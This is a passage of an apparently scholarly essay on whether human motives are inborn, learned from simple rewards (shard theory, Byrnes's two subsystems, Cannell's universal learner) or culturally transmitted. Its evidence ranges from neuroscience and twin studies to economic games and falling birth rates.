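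In *Innateness in Mind*, the most recent book-length case for inborn mental structure, Carruthers concedes a good deal to the critics. He uses "innate" to mean only "unlearned", and calls it a fallacy to treat innate traits as unalterable. People are born disliking bitter tastes, for example, but many come to enjoy them. For him, the open question is how many learning mechanisms people start with and how specialised they are. He thinks many are specialised, citing their likely usefulness to ancestors, their presence in all societies and their early appearance in infants. However, he says he is making the strongest case for his side. He also leaves aside traits that appear through maturation without learning, because researchers find it so hard to separate the two, and much of Elman's argument concerns those traits. The book is therefore better evidence that defenders of innateness have moved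 towards their critics than it is of which side is right.

### Hunger, fear and attachment

Almost all the evidence so far concerns perceiving and knowing, and almost all of it comes from the cortex. Godshatter is about wanting, and the basic mechanisms of wanting lie largely in older structures beneath the cortex. One of these, the hypothalamus, contains cells that drive hunger. In 2011 Scott Sternson's laboratory activated one type of these cells in well-fed mice, and the mice began to eat within minutes, without any training. Carruthers describes the brain's emotional and motivational networks as at least partly distinct from one another, and thinks that even his opponents probably accept this.

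Some motives survive without most of the cortex. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner observed that newborns who lacked nearly all of it still made the usual faces at sweet and bitter tastes. Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sue Hamilton destroyed the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, in newborn hamsters, and reported in 1981 that the animals grew up to play, mate and look after their young. But when the researchers also removed an evolutionarily older part of the cortex near the midline, the hamsters stopped playing and became poor mothers. The division between a flexible cortex that stores knowledge and older structures that produce motives is therefore only approximate.

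One of the rewiring experiments did involve a motive. Normal mice quickly learn to fear a sound that comes before a shock, but are slower to learn to fear a light. *Acceleration of visually cued conditioned fear through the auditory pathway* (Newton, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2004) attributes this difference to wiring. The auditory relay connects directly to the amygdala, which is essential for learning fear, whereas signals from the visual relay mostly take a longer route. The researchers redirected fibres from the eyes into the auditory relay, as Sur's laboratory had done in ferrets. These mice learned to fear a light faster than normal mice did, and the light now activated the amygdala much as a sound would. The new input changed what the mice could quickly learn to fear, but they still had the same fear, and it still came from the amygdala.

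Attachment depends more on experience. In Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children from institutions to either foster care or the usual care, which for most meant staying in the institution. At three and a half, about half of the foster group were securely attached to a caregiver, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. Children evidently need a dependable adult to form a secure attachment. This large effect of the environment is consistent with an inborn need for a caregiver, whom the child has to find. It gives no reason to think that a different upbringing would have made the children want something else instead.

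Plasticity is therefore a weak objection to the claim that people have several inborn motives, but a stronger one to the claim that they have hundreds. Hunger and pain depend on signals from inside the body, and the hypothalamus and brainstem can respond to these without a trained cortex. A desire for high status, like a desire for allies, needs a brain that can recognise its object, and what counts as high rank varies from a chess club to an army. If experience builds the circuits that recognise it, selection could have attached a reward to those circuits only if they reliably develop in a predictable place or send a predictable signal. The reading area shows that even a learned skill can develop in a predictable place, so such an attachment is possible, but researchers would still have to find it.

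## Values learned from simple inborn rewards

Several writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems want what their developers intend, base an account of human motivation on the difficulty of attaching an inborn reward to a learned circuit. They think that people inherit some fairly simple rewards and a very good general ability to learn, and that these together produce most of an adult's values. If they are right, human desires are as varied as Yudkowsky thought, but natural selection did not produce each one separately.

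### Cannell's universal learner

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) appeared on LessWrong, the forum that formed around Yudkowsky's essays. Cannell said its readers had taken their view of the mind from Cosmides and Tooby, who described it as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". He thought neuroscience had since refuted this view, at least for the cortex. He believed that people inherit the machinery for learning and reward, a rough plan of the brain and a small library of simple circuits, and that they learn every significant mental skill, from forming sentences to judging who is attractive.

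Taste shows how little might need to be inborn. Babies are born with taste detectors and a simple rule for what tastes good. Feedback from digestion and general health then revises the rule, and many adults come to enjoy coffee and beer.

Cannell's evidence included the rewired ferrets, as well as blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and interpret the echoes with their visual cortex. He also inferred from the early successes of deep learning that a simple learning method with very little built-in knowledge might be the only practical route to general AI. Tooby's iron law of intelligence, published the same year, implies the opposite, but Cannell's forecast has done far better.

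One commenter objected that many mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born, and that people learn from far less data than neural networks need. Cannell replied that small, short-lived animals have little time to learn, so they rely more on inborn circuits. Another critic asked why parrots are better at language than cats, whose brains are much bigger. Cannell offered to bet that parrots have more neurons in the relevant part of the brain, and cited research showing that the largest parrots have as many there as some monkeys do. The critic conceded the point about cats but noted that chimpanzees have about six billion neurons in their cortex and don't obviously outdo parrots. Cannell suggested that parrots have an unusually long childhood, which may be true but seems ad hoc.

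All of this is about abilities. On motives, Cannell's most striking claim is that the adult mind, measured by its information content, is "99.999% a cultural/memetic construct", so nearly all of it is learned after birth. Even if the figure is right, information is a poor measure of influence. A program that learns to play chess may store millions of numbers, while one line of its code determines whether winning or losing counts as success. If a programmer reverses that line and trains the program again, nearly all the numbers will change. The inborn 0.001% could shape what people learn in the same way.

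### Byrnes's two systems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, has worked out the inborn part in much more detail in a series of posts begun in 2022 and last revised in January 2026. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and amygdala. By this he means that their output is useless early in life, like that of an untrained neural network, and becomes useful only through experience. Byrnes calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem because it sends the learning part its rewards and other training signals.

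Human and squirrel cortex probably learn in similar ways. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes explains why squirrels nevertheless learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status: their brainstems reward different things. (He admits that this is oversimplified.)

The steering part also needs its own senses. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird about to strike, and mice have an inborn circuit that makes them run from it. The visual cortex could learn to recognise the same shape, but nobody could predict which of its cells would do so, so genes cannot connect an escape reflex to them. The mouse therefore detects the bird with the superior colliculus, an older visual structure in the brainstem whose wiring is mostly inborn. Byrnes says he would build both visual systems into a machine, although some authors cite the brain's having two as an example of evolution's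 clumsy design.

Byrnes's long list of inborn drives includes hunger, pain, curiosity, disgust, fear of heights and spiders, a taste for certain landscapes, and whatever drives lie behind love, guilt, envy and the sense of fairness. His view is thus far from a blank-slate account. He has said that he remembers having no complaints about Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* apart from its fifth chapter, where Pinker attacks the idea that brains are mostly general learners.

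In 2022 he guessed that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program), while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Someone may like one brand of chocolate, a certain river, the neighbour next door and thousands of other things, and nobody supposes that there is a gene for each. These are guesses, but they show how both sides of the argument over premise 3 can be partly right. If an average drive took fifty lines, five thousand lines would describe a hundred drives. A hundred is far fewer than the number of things people want, but far more than the two or three rewards that a strict believer in general learning might allow.

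Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of Byrnes's theory, cites some support from anatomy. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the theory well, because a collection of separate drives needs many different parts, whereas a general learner can be built by repeating a few. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and sleep, so we can't tell how much of the variety has to do with motives.

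### Why genes cannot point at an idea

In July 2022, Alex Turner, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, generalized the point about the visual cortex. His main example was the fear of death.

Children acquire the idea of death in different ways and end up with rather different versions of it. If the cortex learns from scratch, the cells that come to represent death will differ from one person to the next. Genes can set up wiring only between places that they can specify before this learning happens. They can connect a reward to the taste buds or to cells in the retina, because those develop in much the same place in everyone, but they can't connect fear to the idea of death, because they have no way to specify which cells will represent it. So if people fear death as such, they must have come to fear it indirectly, through simpler inborn reactions and a lot of learning.

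Turner compared the problem to that of a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but before training starts the programmer cannot write code that finds the concept inside the network and counts the trees.

Turner applied the same reasoning to many other ideas, including thinking about one's family, noticing that someone has higher status, considering an affair, and suspecting a swindle. He concluded that genes cannot build a circuit that responds only to one of these ideas. Several of them resemble mechanisms that Tooby and Cosmides proposed. Suspecting a swindle, for example, is very nearly the same as detecting cheats.

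The argument is good, but it depends on how precisely genes would have to specify the connection. Byrnes, who agrees with Turner, grants that most people may store the idea of death in the same part of the brain, perhaps even to the millimetre, and denies only that they use the same cells. If that part is as predictable as the reading area, genes might need to specify only a rough connection to it, which experience could then refine.

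Turner answered with the case of people blind from birth. He reasoned that their idea of a person must form in a quite different part of the brain than it does in sighted people. If caring about others depended on a circuit that detected that idea in its usual place, blind people would not care about others, but they do. However, blindness rearranges the brain less than he supposed and leaves the usual language areas in place. Nobody has shown that it changes where the idea of a person forms.

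Turner once put the chance that genes can pick out several such ideas at about 8%. He lowered it to 3% after reading about Daniel Lehrman's 1950s criticism of the claim that chicks peck by instinct. Lehrman had pointed to research that traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. That seems a weak reason to lower the estimate, since a response can be an adaptation even if it depends on experience before hatching, as the ducklings' preference for their mother's call does.

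### How a child comes to care about a friend

In September 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, published the positive half of the account, which they called shard theory. They assume that most circuits in the brain start out random, and that the brain learns both by predicting what it will sense next and from reward. In their theory, past rewards build up "shards", which are influences on a person's choices that become active in certain situations, and a person's values are the whole collection of these shards.

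*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner worked, summarises the theory with the example of a friend's smile. Suppose a four-year-old, Anna, meets a boy named Ben at nursery. She has inherited a tendency to look at faces and a reward for being smiled at, but no idea of friendship. She hands Ben a toy brick and he smiles. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, which machine learning researchers call credit assignment. The next time she sees Ben, she is a little more likely to think of giving him something.

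A simple learning rule shows how this adds up. If $V$ is the strength of her inclination to play with Ben, $r$ is the reward she gets and $\alpha$ is how fast she learns, then after each meeting

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha(r - V)$$

If $V$ starts at 0, each meeting brings a reward of 1, and $\alpha = 0.2$, her inclination after ten meetings is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89.

Meanwhile Anna is learning to predict what people will do, and she forms an idea of Ben as someone who has moods and still exists when he isn't there. That idea is active just before many of her rewards, so it gets some of the credit too. One day, when Ben is at home ill, she thinks of him and wants to draw him a picture, although nobody will smile at her for it that morning. She now has a friendship shard. It affects what she does when something reminds her of Ben, but not while she is learning to count.

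Anna gives Ben the brick out of habits that the reward shaped, not in order to get a reward. Turner and Pope compare most shards to a thermostat, which pushes towards an outcome without understanding it. They don't think of shards as little people arguing in the head.

However, under the simple rule, an inclination fades as fast as it forms. After ten meetings without a reward, Anna's would fall from 0.89 to about 0.10, yet people still love friends who died decades ago. Turner and Pope could reply that adults make plans, and that someone who values a friend will keep the photographs and visit the grave. That explains some devotion, but it assumes that the value was already strong enough to prompt the visits. The rule also doesn't explain why Anna should care whether Ben is happy. If her brain rewards only smiles, she should be just as satisfied when Ben is smiling to hide a toothache as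 when he is happy.

Byrnes fills this gap with more inborn drives, such as one to be kind to one's friends. He argues that a person without such drives would have no reason to act ethically except as a means to something else. He points to intelligent sociopaths, who can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but are not moved by the answers. If learning from ordinary rewards were enough to produce concern for others, they should have acquired it along with everything else they learned. They may have had unusual childhoods as well as unusual drives, but the case still suggests that Anna needs to inherit more than a liking for smiles.

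### Miller and the heritability of values

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory as a relatively "Blank Slate" theory. He pointed out that a theory can include a few inborn rewards and still fit that description, since even the strictest behaviourists of the last century accepted that people are born liking sugar. As evidence against shard theory, he cited a large body of research on heritability, most of it from studies of twins.

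Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins are only as closely related as other siblings. Researchers therefore compare how similar the two kinds of twin are. If a trait has a correlation of $r_I$ between identical twins and $r_F$ between fraternal twins, the simplest estimate of heritability is

$$h^2 = 2(r_I - r_F)$$

If identical twins' political views correlated at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, for instance, the heritability estimate would be 0.4. Miller gives about the same figure for political values and the main dimensions of personality. A 2015 review of 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average of 0.49. Miller adds that studies have found some genetic influence on religious belief, sexual jealousy, moral intuitions, taste in food and partners, and vegetarianism. In other animals, a review of 476 estimates found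 an average of 0.24 for behaviour such as aggression, exploration and courtship.

These figures show that genetic differences contribute to differences in what people value, but not that the values are inborn. Tall people are more likely to take up basketball, so a love of basketball is probably heritable to some extent, but that doesn't imply an inborn idea of basketball. If people differ genetically in how much they enjoy novelty or how easily they feel disgust, learning could turn those differences into different politics and diets. Pope replied that he had always assumed that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said that his theory, which concerns how genes have this effect, rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

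Heritability is no better evidence for Miller's own side, since Tooby and Cosmides expect the most important adaptations to show very little of it. Twin studies measure differences between people rather than the shared features that Premise 3 is about.

Miller also argued that if genes merely set up some rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up, but it often rises. The heritability of intelligence goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. This didn't surprise Byrnes, who gave the example of a girl with an inborn leaning towards authoritarian ideas. She can't act on it until she hears some, but by adulthood she will have met many people and read many arguments, and will have had the chance to settle on those that appeal to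 her. People with similar inborn rewards would thus drift towards similar lives. Byrnes also thinks that some rewards change with age regardless of what a person has learned, as sexual desire does at puberty.

Miller's figures on families are harder for shard theory to explain. In most of these studies, growing up in the same home makes people hardly any more alike once researchers have allowed for their genes. If childhood rewards build values, siblings should resemble each other because they had the same parents, rules and meals. Turner and Pope can answer that the experiences that matter are those siblings don't share, such as different friendships. They can also answer that twin studies usually compare people within one culture, so they miss the effects of anything everyone in it experiences. Both answers are reasonable, but neither is evidence that early rewards have the effects shard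 theory requires.

Miller disputed the assumption that the cortex starts out random, citing brain scans that show genetic influence on its structure and connections throughout. Byrnes replied that the assumption is only about local detail. He said the large-scale wiring may well be inborn, just as the programmer of an image-recognition network decides which layer feeds into which before training. This is a fair reply, but inborn wiring can determine a good deal about what a region learns, as the reading area shows.

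Miller replied to Turner that genes never have to locate anything in an adult brain. Genes that happen to build a slightly better organ spread, and nobody needs to know how they do it. Miller said Turner's argument would otherwise prove that evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina. This misses Turner's point, because a spine grows through signals between cells and doesn't have to be connected to something the animal has learned. But Miller was right to distrust an argument from failure of imagination. Turner ruled out one way of building an inborn fear of death, and he and his critics then spent much of the discussion looking for others.

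### How genes might reach a learned concept

A newly hatched chick follows its mother, although its genes cannot contain a picture of her. They give it only a tendency to become attached to a large thing that moves nearby early in its life. In nature that is almost always the mother. The chick then learns what she looks like in detail and will follow nothing else. If a human or a glider is nearby at the right time instead, the chick becomes attached to that.

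Cannell thinks selection used this method many times, and calls it proxy matching. A simple inborn detector responds to roughly the right thing while the brain is learning, and the learned concept then takes over the detector's job. Sexual attraction, for example, might start from a few cues of body shape and face. The method should fail in recognisable ways when something else sets off the detector. His examples are the appeal of pornography and people's anger at objects that have not wronged them.

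Some fears may work like this too. On one recent view, people have no inborn fear of snakes, but snake-like shapes draw their attention, and they readily learn to fear what they attend to. Newborns similarly attend to faces. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman proposed a longer chain, leading from a simple visual cue to a fairly abstract idea. An infant might have an inborn detector for one thing setting another in motion. The thing that causes the motion is usually a hand, so the infant learns to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so the infant can then learn to tell where someone is looking.

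Byrnes's proposal is more general. The brain contains many small learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, and each predicts one inborn reaction, such as tears, goosebumps or laughter. According to Asterisk, babies laugh when they detect a hint of danger but are basically safe, as when someone tickles them. A predictor learns which thoughts tend to come before laughter, and in time it responds to an awkward remark at dinner, where the danger is social. A similar process makes a scientist feel ashamed of a mistake made in front of an admired colleague. The brainstem contains no concept of a scientist, but the predictor has learned that thoughts like these go with an inborn reaction to losing face.

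Turner and Pope accept that such routes exist. Turner insists that imprinting is no exception to his argument, because the chick's inborn detector works on raw sensation and never has to find a concept. A later critic objected that evolution had built complicated systems for controlling the body long before the cortex existed, and that newer parts of the brain learn to predict what those systems do. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but still wanted evidence that this arrangement lets genes reliably influence abstract ideas.

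Genes probably can't connect fear directly to the idea of death. But selection may have shaped a cue that leads nearly everyone with an ordinary childhood to attach a certain concept to a certain feeling. The resulting motive would be both learned and an adaptation, so the dispute is narrower than it first looks.

Kin detection allows a rough test. Cannell suggests that the brain might estimate kinship by how much of its circuitry it devotes to a person, which depends on familiarity. That would be simple and need no inborn idea of a sibling. But familiarity alone can't explain why, in the study by Lieberman and her colleagues, years together made no difference for people who had seen their mother with the baby. A better proxy might have a child first become attached to its mother, as a chick does, and then respond to seeing her with an infant. This is still a proxy, but a rather specialised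 one, and it looks more like something Tooby and Cosmides would propose than like Anna's reward for a smile.

### Shards and godshatter

The godshatter essay and shard theory both start from inborn rewards. Yudkowsky would not object to Cannell's account of taste. Nobody in this debate thinks that people inherit a desire to spread their genes, so they all accept premise 2.

Yudkowsky and Turner differ on what selection can make rewarding. Yudkowsky left open whether people are born able to recognise things like alliances and important truths, or are born with rewards only for something simpler. If Turner is right, the inborn rewards must be for something simpler, such as the feeling of suddenly solving a puzzle. Yudkowsky could accept this without giving up much, but his shards would then no longer match the inborn rewards one for one. Turner has said he thinks human values are closer to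 exaptations than adaptations. Buss and his colleagues define exaptation more strictly, and by their definition many of these values would be by-products of learning.

Turner and Pope also disagree with premise 4, that reasoning arrives late and serves the old rewards. In their account of a single lifetime, rewards shape a child's plans from the start, and each new value affects what the child will do and therefore which rewards come next. A man who has never tried heroin may be quite sure it would be more rewarding than anything he has known, yet refuse it because of his children. His reasoning serves his current values, which can conflict with the rewards that produced them.

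Byrnes's position falls between the two and is the most plausible version of the account. Asterisk reports that he expects hundreds or even thousands of Thought Assessors, about as many as the special-purpose devices that Buller attributed to Tooby and Cosmides. But a Thought Assessor only learns which thoughts should set off an inborn reaction, and doesn't reason about cheats or mates. His version would keep much of premise 3 as a claim about motives but almost none of it as a claim about thinking.

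The theory remains a proposal. Asterisk calls it far from validated in its details and says that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects. In the January 2026 revision of *Two subsystems*, Byrnes still says that nobody knows how the brain implements any of the drives behind sympathy or generosity, and he allows that the circuitry may be very messy. Until someone finds that circuitry, nobody can tell how much of Anna's affection for Ben is inborn.

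## Motives shaped by cultural evolution

People acquire some desires through their own experience and many others from people who already have them. A boy who wants to make a pilgrimage might have wanted to play for the local football club if he had grown up in a different town. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson treat this kind of learning as a second system of inheritance, alongside the genes. If they are right, some human motives are common because they spread easily from person to person, whether or not they ever helped anyone to reproduce.

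### Culture as an inheritance system

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Boyd and Richerson adapted the mathematics of population genetics to beliefs, skills and norms. These vary, and people copy some more often than others, so the mix in a population changes over time. But people inherit their genes once, from two parents, whereas they can learn from teachers, friends and strangers, and can change their minds.

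People can judge an idea on its merits, but this takes effort, so they also use shortcuts. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews several, including prestige bias, a tendency to copy people whom others admire, and conformist bias, a tendency to copy whatever most people do.

Prestige bias makes sense when nobody knows why successful people succeed. A boy can't tell whether the best hunter in his band owes his success to how he strings his bow, how he walks or what he wears, and the hunter may not know either. As Carruthers explains, imitating all of it is sensible, even though the boy will pick up some useless habits.

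A small calculation shows what conformist bias can do. Suppose that each young person looks at three adults at random and adopts a norm if at least two of them follow it. If a fraction $p$ of the adults follow the norm, the fraction among the young will be

$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

When people are disproportionately likely to copy the majority, a norm that 60% of adults follow can rise to 65% in the next generation and to 97% after five. A norm that starts at 40% can fall to 3% in the same time. This can happen even if neither the norm nor its alternative is better, so two neighbouring villages can end up with opposite norms just because they started on different sides of 50%.

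Prestige bias can even spread a norm that leads its followers to have fewer children. In a population where 10% of couples want two children and the rest want four, the small-family norm would soon disappear if all children adopted their parents' preference, because its followers would have half as many children to pass it on to.

Now suppose that half of all children copy an admired adult instead, such as a teacher or an official. Reaching such a position takes years of study, which is easier with a small family, so let adults who want two children be five times as likely to hold one. If $p$ is the share of adults with the small-family norm, then

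$$p' = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2p}{2p + 4(1-p)} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{5p}{5p + (1-p)}$$

The first term covers the children who copy their parents, and the second covers those who copy an admired adult. The table gives the share of people with the small-family norm.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children copy their parents | 10% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
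| Half copy an admired adult | 10% | 20% | 34% | 46% | 56% | 62% |

The norm eventually levels off at 87.5%, by which time the average family has shrunk from 3.8 children to 2.25. The figure of five is invented, but a rare small-family norm would spread as long as its followers were more than one and a half times as likely to be admired.

### Heyes's cognitive gadgets

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich generally assume that genes supply the abilities people use to learn from one another. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn these abilities from others too. Her examples include imitation and mind-reading, which is psychologists' term for working out what someone else believes or wants. She compares these abilities to reading, a specialised skill that depends on the culture a child grows up in.

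To imitate a facial expression, a baby has to match the sight of someone else's face to the feeling of moving its own, which it can't see. Heyes argues that babies learn these matches from mirrors and from adults who imitate them. If so, newborns should not be able to imitate. Janine Oostenbroek and her colleagues tested 106 babies four times in the first nine weeks of life, and reported in 2016 that they had found no sign that the babies copied the gestures they saw.

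In discussing mind-reading, Heyes emphasizes a sign language that deaf children in Nicaragua began to develop in the late 1970s. The first generation of signers had few signs for thinking and knowing, and even as adults they did badly on tests of understanding that others can hold false beliefs. They improved after they learned such signs from younger people.

Heyes thinks that babies inherit a friendlier temperament than other apes do, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general abilities to learn, remember and control themselves.

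Carruthers, by contrast, considers mind-reading an inborn faculty. He also argues that people are born ready to be taught. When an adult makes eye contact with a young child and then demonstrates how to open a box, the child copies even the steps that do nothing, while chimpanzees copy only the ones that work. Children in very different cultures do this. But they have had a few years to learn what eye contact from an adult means, so the result is compatible with Heyes's account.

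Heyes's argument about imitation is stronger than her critics'. Her case on mind-reading is weaker, because evidence that conversation improves an ability doesn't show that conversation creates it. Most children also come to understand false beliefs without lessons, whereas very few teach themselves to read.

Even if Heyes is right about both, the godshatter account is mostly unaffected. Her gadgets are ways of learning and thinking, so her theory conflicts with the specialised reasoning that Tooby and Cosmides proposed, but she thinks people do inherit a taste for company. To show that culture also supplies motives, researchers need evidence about what people in different societies want.

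### Offers to strangers

Some of the best-known evidence comes from games played for money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with an anonymous partner, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the partner can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker can give up some money to fine a player who made a stingy offer. People who cared only about money would give nothing as dictators and would never pay to punish anyone.

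*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports on these games among 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Missouri. The players divided a day's local wage. The researchers measured each community's involvement in markets by the share of calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished.

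Average offers in the dictator game ranged from 26% to 47% across populations, and involvement in markets accounted for 52% of the variation between them. Where the share of food that people bought was 20 percentage points higher, offers were about 2 to 3.4 points higher, depending on the game. Christians and Muslims offered about 6 points more than others in the dictator game and 10 points more in the ultimatum game, but hardly any more when a third party could punish. Compared with a community that buys no food and has a local religion, one that buys all its food and has a world religion has a predicted offer 23 points higher in the dictator game, 20 points higher in the ultimatum game and 11 points higher in the third-party punishment game.

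Willingness to punish was more closely related to community size than to markets. The statistical model predicts that the most common choice in a community of 50 people is to punish no offer, however low, while in a community of 5,000 it is to punish anything short of an equal split. Henrich and his colleagues suggest that gossip is enough to keep people honest in a small community, but that larger ones need many people willing to punish.

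The result for religion is fragile because few players followed a local religion or had no religion, and the link with offers disappeared in analyses that controlled for differences between continents. The link with markets survived those controls, but it has exceptions. The Au of New Guinea, for example, bought only 1% of their food and still made fairly high offers. Involvement in markets also predicts a population's average offer much better than any one person's. All the measured characteristics together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in offers between individual dictators.

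The games also didn't show that markets make people fairer, since fair-minded people might take more readily to trade. Rustagi (2024), in *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, has since found a way to separate these two explanations in Ethiopia. Around 1900, Emperor Menelik's army built camps on easily defended sites in the homeland of the Arsi people, and the camps later became markets. Rustagi compared people who belonged to the same clan and used the same market but lived at different distances from it.

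Living about 1.1 hours' walk farther from a market made people noticeably less inclined to match a partner's generosity in a game, and they spent six fewer hours a month guarding their community's shared forest. Distance mattered where people traded livestock, because a buyer often can't tell whether a cow is sick and has to trust the seller, but it made no difference for markets that mainly sold goods whose quality is easy to check. Rustagi's results, revised in August 2025, are good evidence that trade based on trust encourages cooperation. They don't show whether people adopted a norm from their neighbours or learned from their own dealings that honesty benefited them.

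In a newer experiment, reported in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025), 117 Hadza adults could privately move food between themselves and another member of their camp. When they started with more than the other person, 40.9% gave some away and 30% took even more. Across all the tasks, the most common choice was to take everything. These results complicate some researchers' view that the Hadza's wide food sharing is a sign of an evolved preference for equality. According to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, social pressure and "demand sharing", in which people ask for a share of what others have, help to keep Hadza camps relatively equal.

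This fits Henrich's view that people outside the market economy have no strong inborn wish to be fair to anonymous partners. But Hadza with more experience of other cultures were more willing to accept having less than someone else, so contact with markets may teach people to tolerate inequality as well as to deal honestly with strangers.

People can acquire a taste for fairness from someone else. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, participants first responded to unfair offers in an ultimatum game, then made choices on behalf of another player. Some were paired with a player who disliked unfair offers even when they favored that player. When these participants played for themselves again, they had become more averse to unfair offers in their own favor. A single session can't show that the new preference lasts, but it does show that preferences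 can spread without people being rewarded for their own generosity.

### Why birth rates fell

The fall in birth rates is a more serious case because it involves reproduction, the outcome that natural selection should favor most strongly. Itao (2026), in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, compared birth rates with life expectancy in 237 countries and territories between 1800 and 2020. Until about 1950, the birth rate in countries where it was falling roughly halved whenever life expectancy doubled. Since then, it has fallen much faster, halving with about every twelve years of life expectancy gained. South Korea's total fertility rate was 0.72 children per woman in 2023, about a third of what is needed to replace the population.

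Birth rates in France began to fall in the eighteenth century, long before anyone had the pill or a reliable condom. Couples who limited their families by withdrawal or abstinence must have had some reason to want fewer children. The godshatter essay implies a mismatch explanation, in which contraception has broken the old link between sex, status and children. Contraception did make small families easier, but it doesn't explain why people wanted them.

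*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* extends the mismatch account by adding competition for status. It proposes that people's plans for children depend on whom they compare themselves with, as well as on income and housing. Delaying children to gain status would have benefited our ancestors, because higher rank eventually brought better mates and more resources for a family. In a society where there is always a higher rank to reach, people may keep delaying.

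In 2016, Colleran found no evidence that having fewer children eventually leads to more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, as behavioural ecologists had hoped to show. In the best test, Anna Goodman and her colleagues traced the descendants of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. People with fewer children had better-educated and richer descendants, but fewer of them. Itao accordingly models parents as trying to maximise their children's total economic output. In his model, parents who wanted as many children as possible would spend nothing on education.

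Cultural explanations start from the fact that people learn from others how many children to want. In Brazil, soap operas on the Globo television network featured glamorous women with one child or none. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found in 2012 that women had fewer children once Globo's signal reached their area, and that the effect was largest among poorer women. This is roughly what prestige bias predicts, although the characters were fictional.

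Richerson and Boyd think the Amish and Hutterites still have large families because their customs shut out this kind of influence, according to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hail Richerson & Boyd*.

Another cultural explanation concerns relatives, who have a genetic interest in a woman's children. In *The Cultural Evolution of Low Fertility*, Newson asked women to imagine advising a younger woman about having a baby. Those who imagined advising a daughter were more likely to favour whichever choice would leave her with more children in the long run. As people move to cities and spend more time with friends and colleagues, they hear less of this advice. Norms could then drift towards smaller families even if nobody admires small families. However, the experiment measured only imagined advice, not how advice affects people's decisions.

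Many demographers give prosperity a larger role. *How Many Children in a Family?* describes the view that economic security leads people to care more about education, careers and self-expression, and so to have children later. This view explains the broad trend, but copying can explain why the change often spread so quickly, including to people who were still poor.

The mismatch account explains why the desire for many children is weak enough for other motives to override it, and the cultural account helps to explain which motives did so, where and when. If selection had made people want large families as strongly as they want food, soap operas would not have led them to have fewer children.

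### Evoked culture and the reply from Santa Barbara

Tooby and Cosmides responded to cultural explanations in a 1992 chapter, long before most of this research. They imagine jukeboxes that all contain the same huge set of songs and choose which to play according to the place and time. The jukeboxes in one city would all play the same song, and those in another city would play a different one, although none had learned from any other. Human groups might likewise differ because the same evolved mechanisms respond to different conditions. Tooby and Cosmides call such differences evoked culture.

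Their best example is food sharing among the Aché, whose hunters share meat widely but whose families mostly keep the plants they gather. Hunting depends heavily on luck, so a hunter who shares his meat can eat when he later catches nothing. Gathering is more reliable, so there is less need to share. Because the same people follow both rules, differences in upbringing can't explain the contrast.

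Tooby and Cosmides accept that people also transmit culture, but they argue that a learner has to reconstruct an idea from what other people do and say, rather than copy it directly, and relies on evolved expectations to fill the gaps. Ideas that fit these expectations will spread more easily. That is plausible, but monastic celibacy, ritual fasting and foot-binding have also spread, so these expectations don't do much to determine what people end up wanting.

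If a group's norms are evoked by its conditions, they should change when people move somewhere with different conditions, whereas transmitted norms can persist. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli studied women born and raised in the United States to immigrant parents, and found that those whose parents came from countries with high birth rates tended to have more children. This is hard to explain as evoked culture unless conditions in the women's childhood homes differed in some relevant way.

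Richerson et al. (2016) argued that competition between groups shaped human cooperation. In their account, more effective norms spread because the groups that hold them conquer their neighbours, attract migrants or are imitated. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021) note that humans cooperate more intensely and on a far greater scale than other mammals, a puzzle the theory is meant to explain.

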